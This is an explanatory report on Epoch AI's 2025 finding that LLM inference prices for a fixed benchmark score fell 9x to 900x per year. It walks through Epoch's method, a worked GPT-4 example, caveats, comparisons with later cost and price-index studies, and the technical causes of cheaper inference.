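# Epoch AI's 2025 finding that LLM inference prices fell 9x to 900x per year

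## What Epoch found and how it measured it

A large language model (LLM), the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, takes in text and produces text. A developer pays once to train a model, and then someone pays each time the trained model is run to produce output, which is called inference. Most companies that build products on LLMs leave inference to a provider, either the model's developer or a cloud company, and their software sends requests to the model through an application programming interface (API). The provider bills by the token, a unit of text that is often a word or part of one, and publishes a price per million tokens. Output tokens, which the model writes, usually cost more than input tokens, which it reads. For example, Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2* lists one of the strongest models on sale in late 2026 at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per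 million output tokens.

A cheap model may also be a weak one, so researchers who track the price of AI over time fix a level of ability and look for the cheapest model that reaches it. They usually define that level as a score on a benchmark, a standard set of questions or tasks. In March 2025, Ben Cottier, Ben Snodin, David Owen and Tom Adamczewski of Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, did this for six benchmarks in a short study, *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks*. They found that the price per token of a fixed performance level had fallen by 9x to 900x per year, depending on the benchmark and the level, with a median of 50x. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) lists the study among the organisation's ten most viewed short pieces of the year.

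A price that falls "Nx per year" is divided by N each year. At 9x per year, a $10 price falls to $1.11 after one year, a cut of 89%. At 50x it falls to 20 cents, and at 900x to about one cent, a cut of 99.9%. The price halves every 115 days at 9x, every 65 days at 50x and every 37 days at 900x.

In November 2024, before Epoch's analysis, Guido Appenzeller of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz estimated in *Welcome to LLMflation* that the price of a given level of performance was falling about 10x per year. He took old list prices from the Internet Archive and looked for the cheapest model in each month that reached a given score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. In November 2021, only OpenAI's GPT-3 could score 42, at $60 per million tokens. Three years later, a small Llama model from Meta did so for $0.06, a thousandfold fall, or 10x per year. For a score of 83, which no model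 had reached before GPT-4 in March 2023, the price fell 62-fold in 20 months, or about 12x per year. Appenzeller warned that developers may have trained their models on MMLU questions, and that his search, which covered only OpenAI, Anthropic and Llama models, could have missed cheaper ones.

The two studies agree where they overlap. Epoch's price for GPT-3's level on MMLU fell from $60 in November 2021 to $0.07 in October 2024, which is between 10x and 11x per year from the first price to the last. Epoch's median is higher mostly because it added harder benchmarks and newer performance levels. Later studies, which count the full cost of running a benchmark, have produced estimates closer to Appenzeller's. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) estimate 5x to 10x per year in *The Price of Progress*, and Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate 13x in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative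 technology*.

### Prices and scores

Epoch combined its own records with those of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models and tracks what providers charge for them. The trends are based on 36 unique price observations. Nine of these, for GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 models, came from Epoch's database because Artificial Analysis had no public prices for them. When a provider changed the price of an existing model, Epoch recorded the new price as a separate observation with its own date, so GPT-3 appears twice, first at $60 and then, from September 2022, at $20.

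Each model has at least two prices, and the method needs one. Epoch followed the practice of Artificial Analysis at the time and took an average with three parts input to one part output. OpenAI's *GPT-4* page lists $30 for input and $60 for output, so the single price is

(3 × $30 + 1 × $60) / 4 = $37.50 per million tokens.

The choice of weights changes a model's calculated price considerably. Claude Fable 5.2 comes to $16 by the same formula. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking Methodology* now weights cached input, fresh input and output 7:2:1, where cached input is text that the provider has already processed and bills at a discount. With those weights and Anthropic's price of $0.20 for cached input, the same model comes to $5.74. The weights affect a trend less, because Epoch used one formula throughout. Its choice affects the measured rate only to the extent that the ratio of output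 to input prices differed between older and newer models.

Where a model cost more in versions that accept longer texts, Epoch used the price of the version with the shortest limit. Microsoft's *Introducing GPT-4 in Azure OpenAI Service* lists the 2023 version of GPT-4 that could handle 32,000 tokens at a time at exactly twice the price of the 8,000-token version, so using the longer version would have started GPT-4's series at $75. Epoch also used the developer's own price where there was one. For open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download and serve) without a developer's API, such as Llama, it used the median price across providers.

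That median covers a wide spread. *Observations About LLM Inference Pricing*, a brief survey by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit research group, found large differences between providers' list prices for the same model and concluded that list prices are probably not a precise tool for studying trends in inference cost. A buyer who shopped around could have paid less than Epoch's figure for Llama. The amount of text in a million tokens also varies somewhat between models, because they split text into tokens differently and providers generally charge for the model's own tokens, as Artificial Analysis points out.

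Epoch left out reasoning models, which write long intermediate working before they answer. Such a model may generate many times more tokens than an ordinary one on the same question, so its price per token is a poor guide to what the answer costs. If it charges half as much per token but writes ten times as many, the answer costs five times as much. Gundlach and colleagues give the same reason for measuring the whole cost of a benchmark run. The exclusion makes the remaining prices comparable, but it also means that the 9x to 900x range doesn't cover reasoning models. Cottier (2025), in *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, a talk he gave two months after the study, said that reasoning models do better the more their users spend on running them, especially in coding, mathematics and science.

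Epoch used scores from six benchmarks. For each one, it tracked the price of reaching several performance levels, each defined as the score of a particular model.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Levels with a trend |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | General knowledge | 5, from GPT-3 (43.9%) to GPT-4 Turbo (87%) |
| GPQA Diamond | PhD-level science questions | 4, from GPT-4 (33%) to Claude 3.5 Sonnet (56%) |
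| MATH-500 | Mathematics problems | 3, from GPT-3.5 Turbo (44%) to GPT-4o (79%) |
| MATH level 5 | Advanced mathematics problems | 3, from GPT-4 (23%) to GPT-4o (48%) |
| HumanEval | Writing code | 2, GPT-4 (67%) and GPT-3.5 Turbo (71%) |
| Chatbot Arena | Human judges choose between two chatbots' answers; the score is an Elo rating, as in chess | 4, from GPT-3.5 Turbo (1,106) to GPT-4o (1,285) |

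Most of the benchmark scores came from Artificial Analysis. Epoch ran MATH level 5 itself, and also ran GPQA Diamond on models that Artificial Analysis had not tested. It filled the other gaps with scores from Papers with Code, a website that collected benchmark results, or from developers' own reports.

### From prices to a yearly rate

Epoch AI turned these data into rates in four steps.

1. Go through the models on one benchmark in order of release. Whenever a model beats all earlier ones, make its score a performance level.
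2. For each level, go through the models again by release date. Keep a model if it scores at or above the level and costs less than every earlier model that did so.
3. Fit a straight line to the logarithm of the kept prices against their dates: ln P = a − bt, where P is the price and t the time in years. The price then falls by a factor of e^b each year, and this factor is the N in "Nx per year".
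4. Discard any line that rests on fewer than four prices.

A straight line on a logarithmic scale describes a price that falls by the same proportion every year. Epoch also fitted a straight line to the prices themselves, but the logarithmic fit scored much better on the Bayesian Information Criterion, a standard measure of model fit that penalizes complexity.

The procedure yields 21 trends, each with between four and nine prices. The slowest, at about 9x per year, follow GPT-3.5 Turbo's level on general knowledge and coding, and the fastest, at 900x, follows GPT-4o's level on GPQA Diamond. The trends are not independent, because they draw on the same set of 36 prices and 19 of them end on one of three models: Microsoft's Phi 4, at $0.12, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B and Gemini 2.0 Flash, at $0.07 and $0.18. If Google had priced its two small models differently, ten of the trends would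 have changed. The median of 50x is a fair summary of Epoch's table, but it rests on less evidence than 21 separate measurements would provide.

### A worked example: GPT-4's level on GPQA Diamond

The study's main example is the price of matching GPT-4 on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in physics, chemistry and biology. GPT-4 scored 33%, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Epoch had no result for the original March 2023 version of GPT-4, so it assumed that version matched the June 2023 one because the two performed similarly on many other tests. Over time, six models each set a new lowest price for scoring 33% or better.

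| Release date | Model | Score | Price per million tokens | Price on the fitted line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 March 2023 | GPT-4 | 33% | $37.50 | $53.03 |
| 6 November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | $15.00 | $4.68 |
| 26 February 2024 | Mistral Large | 36% | $6.00 | $1.49 |
| 4 March 2024 | Claude 3 Haiku | 33% | $0.50 | $1.38 |
| 10 May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 39% | $0.13 | $0.70 |
| 13 December 2024 | Phi 4 | 53% | $0.12 | $0.08 |

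The simplest way to get a yearly rate is to compare the two ends. The price fell by a factor of 37.50 / 0.12 = 312.5 over 640 days, or 1.75 years. The yearly factor is the number that gives 312.5 when raised to the power 1.75:

312.5^(1/1.75) ≈ 26, so about 26x per year.

The fitted line starts at $53.03 and ends at $0.08, a factor of about 663 over the same period:

663^(1/1.75) ≈ 41, which Epoch rounds to 40x per year.

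The two rates differ because the end-to-end rate uses only the first and last prices, while the line uses all six. Prices fell by a factor of 2.5 in the first eight months, then by a factor of 115 in the six months from GPT-4 Turbo to Gemini 1.5 Flash, and then hardly at all for the rest of 2024. The $15 and $6 prices therefore lie well above the line, and the $0.50 and $0.13 prices well below it. This makes the line steeper than the direct path from the first price to the last, so it starts above GPT-4's actual price and ends below Phi 4's. Neither rate resembles what a customer would have seen at the time; for example, the price fell twelvefold within a single week, between Mistral Large and Claude 3 Haiku.

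Because the method keeps only record-low prices, a month without a new low adds no point to the line. Phi 4 still held the record when Google released Gemini 2.0 Flash at $0.18 on 5 February 2025, and an end-to-end rate measured up to that date would be about 21x rather than 26x. But the method also doesn't count quality above the level. Phi 4 scored 53%, so a customer who paid $0.12 for it in December 2024 got a considerably better model than the GPT-4 of 2023.

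### Checks and caveats

A falling price per token would be misleading if newer models also used more tokens to reach the same score. Epoch AI checked this using its own benchmark results, which include the number of tokens used in each run. It estimated six trends in the cost of running a benchmark and found declines similar to those in price per token. The largest gap was at Claude 3.5 Sonnet's level of performance on GPQA Diamond, where the cost of a run fell 200x per year and the price per token fell 400x. Price per token was therefore a tolerable proxy for cost for ordinary models up to early 2025, though it could overstate the rate of decline by a factor of two.

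Scores are also noisy. Epoch and Artificial Analysis tested 33 of the same models on GPQA Diamond, and their scores differed by 2.9 percentage points on average, with neither consistently higher. Epoch considered this normal because the standard error of its own scores is about 3 points. But under the rule in step 2, a model that misses a level by even one point is excluded from the series.

This matters more at some performance levels than at others. In the worked example, Claude 3 Haiku scored exactly 33%. If it had scored 32%, two slightly more expensive models from April 2024 would have replaced it, and a line refitted to Epoch's prices would still fall by about 40x per year. The trend for GPT-4o's level, which produced the 900x figure at the top of Epoch's range, is much more sensitive to a one-point change. It has only four prices, spread over seven months, and the lowest is for Phi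 4, which scored exactly the required 53%. If Phi 4 had scored 52%, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash would have set the later record lows, and the refitted line would fall by about 150x per year.

Epoch also cautioned that developers may accidentally train a model on benchmark questions or let their knowledge of a benchmark shape the training, which it thought had become more common since 2024. A small, cheap model may then match GPT-4's score but do worse at other work, in which case the price of real ability has fallen more slowly than the price of a given score. Epoch did not estimate the size of this effect. The six benchmarks also don't cover everything customers pay for, such as output speed. Epoch was less worried that it had overlooked cheaper models, because it thought the cheapest model at a given performance level tends to be well known.

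The fastest declines all began after January 2024, so Epoch had little more than a year of evidence for them and wrote that it was "less clear that those will persist". In his talk, Cottier also thought it was unclear whether prices would keep falling so fast in the coming years. But he was fairly confident that once a new capability appears in the most advanced models, using it soon becomes much cheaper.

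## What other ways of measuring the fall have found

Epoch based its 2025 rates on token prices and followed only the cheapest model at each benchmark score. Other researchers have changed one or both of these choices. Some measure the cost of running a whole benchmark, which lets them include reasoning models. Others build price indices, like those economists use for computers, that cover the whole range of models on sale. Estimates from these studies range from 1.07x to about 65x per year.

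### The cost of running a benchmark

At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Gundlach and colleagues recovered old prices from archived copies of Artificial Analysis' website and took the lowest price on offer for each model. They multiplied these prices by the token counts that Epoch publishes for its own benchmark runs. The data run from April 2024 to November 2025 and cover three benchmarks: GPQA Diamond, a mock version of the AIME (an American mathematics competition for school students), and SWE-bench Verified, a set of software engineering tasks. For each benchmark they fitted the equation

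ln(run cost) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × t + error,

where t is time in years and logit(score) is ln(score / (1 − score)). The β₁ term allows for the higher cost of running better models. β₂ is then the yearly change in log cost at a given score, and the cost falls by a factor of e^(−β₂) each year.

The main estimates leave out any model that an earlier one beat on both score and cost. The paper first appeared in November 2025, and the March 2026 revision gives these rates:

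| Benchmark | Fall per year, best models for their cost | 90% interval | Fall per year, all models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3x | 2.4x to 11.5x | 3.8x |
| AIME | 11.7x | 5.3x to 25.9x | 7.0x |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7x | 0.7x to 32.2x | 1.6x |

A rate below 1x means that costs rose. The SWE-bench estimate uses only 13 observations, and its interval runs from costs rising by almost half each year to costs falling 32-fold. The other two intervals lie wholly below Epoch's 2025 median of 50x. Costs fell more slowly across all models. The researchers think this is probably because many developers are also trying to improve other things, such as speed.

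Gundlach and colleagues give three reasons for finding a smaller fall than Epoch did. They count the tokens models use, and recent models use more. Their data start in April 2024, so they miss the market's early years, when prices may have fallen unusually fast. They also have almost ten times as many models per benchmark as Epoch.

Token use matters here mainly because the sample includes reasoning models. Epoch found that it made little difference for ordinary ones. The start date probably matters too, though Epoch's fastest trends began in 2024 rather than in the early years. In Epoch's GPT-4 example, the price had dropped from $37.50 to $0.50 by early March 2024, a month before Gundlach's data begin. From then until Phi 4 arrived in December, it fell only fourfold, or about 6x per year, which is close to Gundlach's rate for the same benchmark. Epoch's steepest trends were also too sensitive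 to single models, and the larger sample makes the new estimates less so.

Epoch has since moved from measuring token prices to measuring the cost of answers. The 13x rate that Roodman and Bye summarize comes from a longer report, Roodman's *The plunging price of thought* (2026), which Emberson co-wrote. They took five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess, and looked for the cheapest combination of model and settings that reached a given score at different dates since 2023. Settings matter because users can often choose how much reasoning a model writes out. On average the cost fell by 47% per quarter, which leaves 0.53⁴ ≈ 0.08 of the original cost after a year, a fall of about 13x. Roodman and Bye report rates of 7x to 10x per year on game-based puzzles and 16x to 19x on mathematics. They take coarser evidence to suggest that prices have fallen at a similar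 pace since late 2021, which fits Appenzeller's estimate of 10x.

The price in their main example fell much faster than the average. On 31 January 2025, OpenAI released a reasoning model that could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for about $0.30 per question. Just under 18 months later, its GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004 per question. That is a 725-fold fall, or a little over 80x per year. Roodman and Bye call the earlier model o3, but it was almost certainly the smaller o3-mini. *Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) includes o3-mini but not o3 in its set of models released by February 2025.

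Erol and colleagues at Stanford University measured the expected cost of a correct answer. Their "cost-of-pass" is the cost of one attempt divided by the probability that it succeeds. A model that costs 2 cents per attempt and is right 40% of the time therefore has a cost-of-pass of 5 cents. For each problem, they took the cheapest option among the available models and a human expert. Between May 2024 and February 2025, this cost halved every 2.6 months on MATH-500 and every 7.1 months on the 2024 AIME. Gundlach and colleagues convert these rates to annual declines of 24.5x and 3.23x.

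Cheaper inference accounts for only part of this fall. When no model can solve a problem, the method counts the expert's fee as the cost, so the average also drops when a new model solves a problem that previously needed a person. Erol and colleagues fitted a curve that levels off at a constant, and the halving times describe only the part of the cost above that constant. The total cost may therefore have fallen more slowly than the converted rates.

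The cost of running some benchmarks has fallen faster than Epoch's 2025 median. WeirdML is a benchmark of 19 unusual machine-learning tasks in which a model writes code and revises it after feedback. From mid-2023 to mid-2025, the cost of reaching a given score on it fell roughly 65x per year, halving about every two months. Other reasonable ways of fitting the trend give rates from 33x to 146x per year. Counting the tokens used therefore doesn't always give a slow rate of decline, and the rate also depends on the benchmark and period chosen.

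In *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x*, an August 2026 post on CatalystNeuro's company blog, Benjamin Dichter found that the cost per task of a given level of AI performance had fallen about 30-fold in a year. He used Artificial Analysis' cost figures and measured performance with its Intelligence Index, a weighted average of nine tests. The cost of one level fell from $1.22 per task in February 2026 to $0.022 in August, a 56-fold drop in under six months.

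### Price indices

Measuring how prices have changed across a whole market requires more than the price of its cheapest product. One standard tool is a matched-model index, which compares each product's price with its price a month earlier and averages the changes. This works poorly when most of the improvement comes from new products, because a new product has no earlier price. A quality-adjusted, or hedonic, index estimates how price depends on quality across the products on sale, then tracks the price of a fixed level of quality.

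Suppose three models enter a market a year apart. Each is twice as capable as the last and slightly cheaper, and each model's price falls 2% a year after launch.

| Model | Capability | Price at the start | Price after one year | Price after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | $10.00 | $9.80 | $9.60 |
| B | 2 | not on sale | $9.00 | $8.82 |
| C | 4 | not on sale | not on sale | $8.00 |

A matched-model index records only the drift in each model's own price, about 4% over two years. But the lowest price per unit of capability falls 80%, from $10 to $4.50 and then to $2. A quality-adjusted index is meant to capture this larger fall.

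Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, uses a similar example and then builds both kinds of index for text and code models. Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, used list prices per token from January 2025 to July 2026, with the same three-to-one weighting of input and output as Epoch. A statistical model borrowed from educational testing turned scores on 64 benchmarks into one capability number for each AI model. The quality-adjusted index comes from the regression

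ln P = α + β × capability + δₜ + error,

where β is the increase in log price that goes with one more unit of capability, and δₜ is the price level in month t after allowing for capability. From one month to the next,

change in δₜ = change in average ln P − β × change in average capability.

The average log price of the models on sale rose by 0.07 a year. Their capability also rose, by an amount worth 0.58 a year in the regression, so the index fell by 0.58 − 0.07 = 0.51 a year. Expressed as in the other studies, the fall is e^0.51 ≈ 1.7x per year, with a 95% interval from 1.1x to 2.4x. Zhu's matched-model indices fell by only 0.07 a year in logs, or 1.07x.

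The fall came in steps as new models arrived. Half of it came in February and September 2025, when models including DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini and GPT-5 nano entered the data. The index did not fall between January and July 2026. An earlier version of the paper reported a faster decline of 0.73 a year, but Zhu found that the drop in the final month of its data reflected a switch to a different source of prices.

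The result also depends on how well the benchmarks measure capability. Zhu tried three ways of handling errors in the capability estimates. The method chosen in advance gives the 0.51 figure, but it tends to understate the link between capability and price. The other two give 0.75 and 0.89.

Zhu then looked for signs that models had been trained on benchmark questions, a problem called contamination that Epoch had warned of in 2025. Ten benchmarks link older and newer models on the same capability scale. Zhu could check nine of them for whether models of equal overall capability but different release years scored differently, and on six they did. Contamination would produce these differences, but other changes in models between years might too.

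Removing the six suspect benchmarks left the ranking of models almost unchanged, with a rank correlation of 0.998. But it lowered the estimated fall to between 0.34 and 0.38 a year, or 1.4x to 1.5x, and under two of the three methods the interval then includes zero. The estimate changed because the index depends on the distances between models as well as their order. Without the six benchmarks, the models on sale still gained about as much capability, but each unit of capability was associated with a smaller difference in price, so the same gain implied a smaller fall in price. Zhu's test shows that contamination could greatly affect an index, but it doesn't measure the effect on the price of reaching a particular score.

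The OECD built an earlier quality-adjusted price index that also covers kinds of AI other than text and code. Zhu reports that it fell by about 80% between March 2023 and January 2025. A fall to one fifth over 22 months is 5^(12/22) ≈ 2.4x per year, at the top of Zhu's range.

In *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), Du, at Wuhan University, compiled 62 list prices from 2020 to 2026 and sorted the models into economy, middle and flagship tiers. Prices fell 1.9x per year in the economy tier (halving every 1.10 years) and 1.6x per year in the middle tier (halving every 1.55 years), with no clear trend for flagships. The trend lines fit the data loosely. Du also defined the tiers partly by price, so a model that becomes much cheaper may count towards a lower tier instead of pulling down prices in its old one. The main trends are not adjusted for capability either, so they are better read as changes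 in the price of each class of product than in the price of a given ability.

### How the rates compare

| Study | Unit | Period | Models covered | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appenzeller | Price per token at a fixed score | Nov 2021 to Nov 2024 | OpenAI, Anthropic and Llama | About 10x |
| Epoch AI, 2025 | Price per token at a fixed score | Nov 2021 to Feb 2025 | Cheapest, without reasoning models | 9x to 900x, median 50x |
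| Gundlach and colleagues | Benchmark run cost at a given score | Apr 2024 to Nov 2025 | Best for their cost | 5.3x, 11.7x and 4.7x |
| Roodman | Cost per question at a fixed score | 2023 to mid-2026 | Cheapest model and setting | 13x |
| Erol and colleagues | Expected cost of a correct answer | May 2024 to Feb 2025 | Ten models and a human expert | 24.5x and 3.23x |
| WeirdML data | Cost per task at a fixed score | Mid-2023 to mid-2025 | Cheapest of the major API models | About 65x |
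| CatalystNeuro | Cost per task at a fixed index level | Aug 2025 to Aug 2026 | Cheapest tested by Artificial Analysis | About 30x |
| Zhu, matched-model | Price per token of existing models | Jan 2025 to Jul 2026 | Text and code models on sale | 1.07x |
| Zhu, quality-adjusted | Price per token at constant capability | Jan 2025 to Jul 2026 | 355 text and code models | 1.7x (1.4x to 2.4x across methods) |
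| OECD | Quality-adjusted price | Mar 2023 to Jan 2025 | Several kinds of AI | 2.4x |
| Du | List price per token within a tier | 2020 to 2026 | 62 price records | 1.9x (economy), 1.6x (middle) |

A rate for the cheapest qualifying model and a rate for the whole market can differ widely and both be right. If 100 equally capable models all cost $1 per million tokens and another is released at 10 cents, the lowest price falls tenfold, but the geometric mean of all the prices falls by only about 2%. Only customers who switch to the new model get the saving.

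Zhu's main index also doesn't weight models by how much customers use them. Zhu tested the effect of weighting on 56 models with 2025 usage data from OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many providers. Quality-adjusted prices fell by an estimated 7x or so per year without weights and about 22x per year when weighted by use. The sample is small and comes from one marketplace, but it suggests that prices of the models people choose may have fallen much faster than the main index implies.

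Zhu's figures for the cheapest models still conflict with Roodman's. Among models above the median capability of January 2025, Zhu found that the lowest price per token fell by only 1.6x per year, and among those above the 75th percentile it fell by 2.3x. Roodman's 13x covers a longer period that includes these months. If Zhu's and Roodman's rates both held for the same models and abilities, the number of tokens needed for a given score would have had to fall by about 6x to 8x per year. But Gundlach and colleagues emphasize that newer models use more tokens. Both could be true if reasoning models use far more tokens than ordinary ones but newer reasoning models need far fewer than older ones to reach the same score. Some of the gap may also come from differences in the benchmarks and performance levels.

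Zhu's attempt to measure the price of a completed task can't show whether that price rose or fell, because all of its estimates are compatible with either. Artificial Analysis measured the token counts only once, in July or August 2026, and Zhu had to apply them to earlier months. The data also cover only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch's cost frontier between April 2025 and July 2026, so they miss most of the models behind Epoch's result for those months. A proper test would need monthly token counts, as Zhu recommends, and would need to include the cheap models that set Epoch's record lows.

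## Why prices fell faster for some performance levels than others

The fastest rate in Epoch AI's 2025 study is 100 times the slowest, but the total price drops were much closer in size. The price of matching GPT-3.5 Turbo's performance on MMLU fell 29-fold, from $2.00 in March 2023 to $0.07 in October 2024. The price of matching its performance on HumanEval fell 27-fold in 18 months, from $3.25 to $0.12. Refitting lines to the prices in Epoch AI's table gives about 9x per year for both. The 900x rate is for GPT-4o's performance on GPQA Diamond, where the price fell 63-fold in seven months.

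### A 63-fold fall that became 900x per year

| Date | Model | Price per million tokens | Fall from previous price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 May 2024 | GPT-4o | $7.50 | |
| 20 June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $6.00 | 1.25x |
| 24 September 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | $2.19 | 2.7x |
| 13 December 2024 | Phi 4 | $0.12 | 18x |

At this pace, the price would have fallen almost 1,200x over a full year. The fitted line gives just under 900x. Most of that rate is due to Phi 4. A line through the first three prices falls by only about 30x per year, and Epoch would have discarded it for having fewer than four prices. Without Phi 4, later models would have taken its place, and the rate would be about 150x per year.

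The trend also ends on the day Phi 4 came out, which gives a rate of almost 1,200x per year between its first and last points. The last price in the data is from 5 February 2025, eight weeks later, with no new low in between. Including those weeks lowers the rate to about 280x. If the price had stayed at $0.12 until the level was 19 months old, the age of GPT-3.5 Turbo's level at the end of its MMLU trend, the rate would have been about 14x.

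The price of matching GPT-4o also fell by about 700x per year on both MATH-500 and MATH level 5. But those two trends consist of the same four models at the same prices, so they amount to one observation, and they too end with Phi 4. The slowest rate, 9x per year, is also sensitive to the starting performance level. GPT-3.5, released three months before GPT-3.5 Turbo, scored three points lower on MMLU and cost $20 instead of $2. Starting from its level gives about 16x per year.

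### Date, performance level and age

Prices may have fallen faster in some years than in others, or faster for hard performance levels than for easy ones. They may also fall fastest just after a model first reaches a level. Some evidence supports each explanation, but the three are easy to confuse because the hardest levels are usually also the newest.

Epoch favoured timing as the explanation. When it removed all prices from before January 2024, the median rate rose from 50x to 200x per year, and it concluded that price falls had recently sped up across benchmarks and performance levels. Refitting the trends from Epoch's table, again with at least four prices each, also gives a median of about 200x, but four of the trends slow down. For example, the rate for GPT-3's level on MMLU drops from about 12x to under 4x, and the rate for GPT-4's level on GPQA Diamond from 40x to 25x. GPT-4 Turbo's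 level on Chatbot Arena has only four prices left, all from May to September 2024, which give a rate of about 30,000x per year. Some of the increase in the median therefore probably comes from fitting lines to shorter periods.

The evidence from other years is mixed. Roodman and Bye think the average pace has been about the same since late 2021. In August 2026, CatalystNeuro described the decline as accelerating. Zhu's quality-adjusted index, however, did not fall between January and July of that year.

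Gundlach and colleagues sorted models into bands by GPQA Diamond score and fitted a separate trend to the cheapest models in each band. The cost of a benchmark run fell 31x per year in the top band and 1.7x per year in the bottom one. However, the top band differs in timing as well as difficulty, because models reached it later.

OpenAI released GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 eight days apart in March 2023, so release date and age can't explain why prices for their performance levels fell at different rates. In Epoch's Chatbot Arena data, Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B set the lowest price for both levels in October 2024, at $0.07. By then the price had fallen 29-fold from $2.00 for GPT-3.5 Turbo's level and 536-fold from $37.50 for GPT-4's. The fitted rates are about 10x and 76x per year. The price of GPT-4's level fell faster because it started far higher and the same small, cheap model eventually surpassed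 both levels.

Roodman and Bye also found that prices fall fastest when a performance level is new. The cost of reaching a new level falls by 66% per quarter at first, a rate of 75x per year. Two years later, it falls by 32% per quarter, or 4.7x per year. They suggest that a company can briefly charge a premium when its model is the only one that reaches a level, until competitors and better technology bring the price down.

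Epoch's older prices don't fit this pattern well. On GPQA Diamond, each level's price fell by the following amounts in its first eight months:

| Level | First reached | Price then | Lowest price eight months later | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (33%) | March 2023 | $37.50 | $15.00 | 2.5x |
| GPT-4 Turbo (50%) | November 2023 | $15.00 | $6.00 | 2.5x |
| GPT-4o (53%) | May 2024 | $7.50 | $0.12 | 63x |
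| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (56%) | June 2024 | $6.00 | $0.18 | 33x |

GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o scored only three points apart, about the margin of error, yet one price fell 2.5-fold and the other 63-fold, so difficulty probably isn't the main reason for the differences here. The date seems to matter most in this case, since very cheap models that could pass these levels arrived in December 2024 and February 2025. Age can't explain the differences, because it is the same in every row.

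A performance level's difficulty, its age (the time since a model first reached it), and the current date probably all affect how fast its price falls. A single benchmark can't separate their effects, because each new level is by definition harder than the last. Difficulty therefore rises with the date a model first reached the level, which is the current date minus the level's age. A better test would combine several benchmarks and track the prices of easy and hard levels that models first reached at about the same time, as with GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. The WeirdML analysis, *Inference costs for hard coding tasks halve roughly every two months*, has part of what such a test needs. It tracks the cost of reaching each score from 5% to 85%, in steps of five percentage points, from the time a model first reached it. Future prices will also help. If age matters most, the levels that models first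 reached in 2026 should get cheaper more slowly by 2028, even while the price of newer levels falls quickly. If the date matters most, price declines for old and new levels should speed up or slow down together.

### How models became cheaper to run

Epoch mentioned smaller models and more cost-effective hardware as well-known causes of the price falls, but did not estimate how much either contributed. Model size affects price because a computer has to load a model's active parameters from memory and calculate with them for every token it writes. Both the calculations and the memory traffic grow in proportion to the number of active parameters, as Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues explain in *How fast is algorithmic progress in AI inference*, an earlier analysis on the forum LessWrong.

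Developers can reduce the number of parameters a model needs for each token in several ways. In distillation, they train a small model to imitate the outputs of a larger one, which can make it much better than most models its size. They can also train a small model on more text than usual, which costs more once but saves money each time someone uses the model. A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token, chosen by a routing component. If such a model has 100 billion parameters and uses 10 billion at a time, each token needs about a tenth of the calculation it would need in a dense model of the same size, which uses all its parameters for every token.

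Other techniques lower the cost of running a model of a given size. In speculative sampling, for example, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them together, which is faster than generating them one by one. Providers also store intermediate results for text the model has already processed, so they don't have to compute them again.

Some of these methods may help more at harder levels. Gundlach and colleagues found that, among open-weight models, dense models were the cheapest way to get a low score on GPQA Diamond, while mixture-of-experts models were often the cheapest way to get a higher score. They suggest that each expert has to be above a certain size to be useful, so splitting up a small model doesn't help. But the mixture-of-experts models were often newer and may have had other improvements. The type of task also matters. Erol and colleagues found that small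 models did the most to reduce the cost of basic arithmetic problems, large models did the most for questions that require knowledge, and reasoning models did the most for complex mathematics.

Newer models can also use fewer tokens. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* gives an example from FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. The number of output tokens needed to reach the same score fell from 43 million to 5 million in eight months, but the cost fell only about threefold. The newer model must therefore have cost almost three times as much per token, and a study of token prices alone would not have shown the saving.

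### How much each cause contributed

Gundlach and colleagues split the fall in cost among algorithms, hardware and competition. They count any technical improvement other than better hardware as algorithms, including distillation and mixture-of-experts designs. They assume that the prices of open-weight models stay close to the cost of running them, because any company can host the same model and undercut an expensive seller. If so, the fall in open-weight prices reflects technical progress, and dividing it by the improvement in hardware gives the contribution of algorithms.

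| Yearly factor, best models for their cost | GPQA Diamond | AIME |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in cost, all models | 5.3x | 11.7x |
| Fall in cost, open-weight models | 4.6x | 4.7x |
| Hardware | 1.43x | 1.43x |
| Algorithms (open-weight fall divided by hardware) | 3.2x | 3.3x |
| Competition (all models divided by open-weight) | 1.2x | 2.5x |

The paper estimates competition by comparing closed models with open-weight ones. The last row uses all models instead, which probably makes the effect look somewhat smaller.

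The hardware figure is slightly too high. The researchers assumed hardware costs fall by 30% a year, which gives 1 / 0.7 ≈ 1.43x. But their source, a 2024 Epoch study by Robi Rahman, found that performance per dollar improves by about 30% a year, or 1.3x. Using 1.3x raises the contribution of algorithms to about 3.5x or 3.6x.

The 90% interval for the fall in open-weight prices on GPQA Diamond runs from 2.2x to 9.6x per year. That range includes the 5.3x fall for all models, so the competition effect on that benchmark could easily be zero. The estimate also depends on which models are included. Across all open-weight models, rather than only the best for their cost, the GPQA Diamond fall was only 1.2x per year, less than the improvement in hardware alone. The earlier LessWrong analysis estimated the fall in open-weight prices at about 12x per year with one method and 3x to 4x with another.

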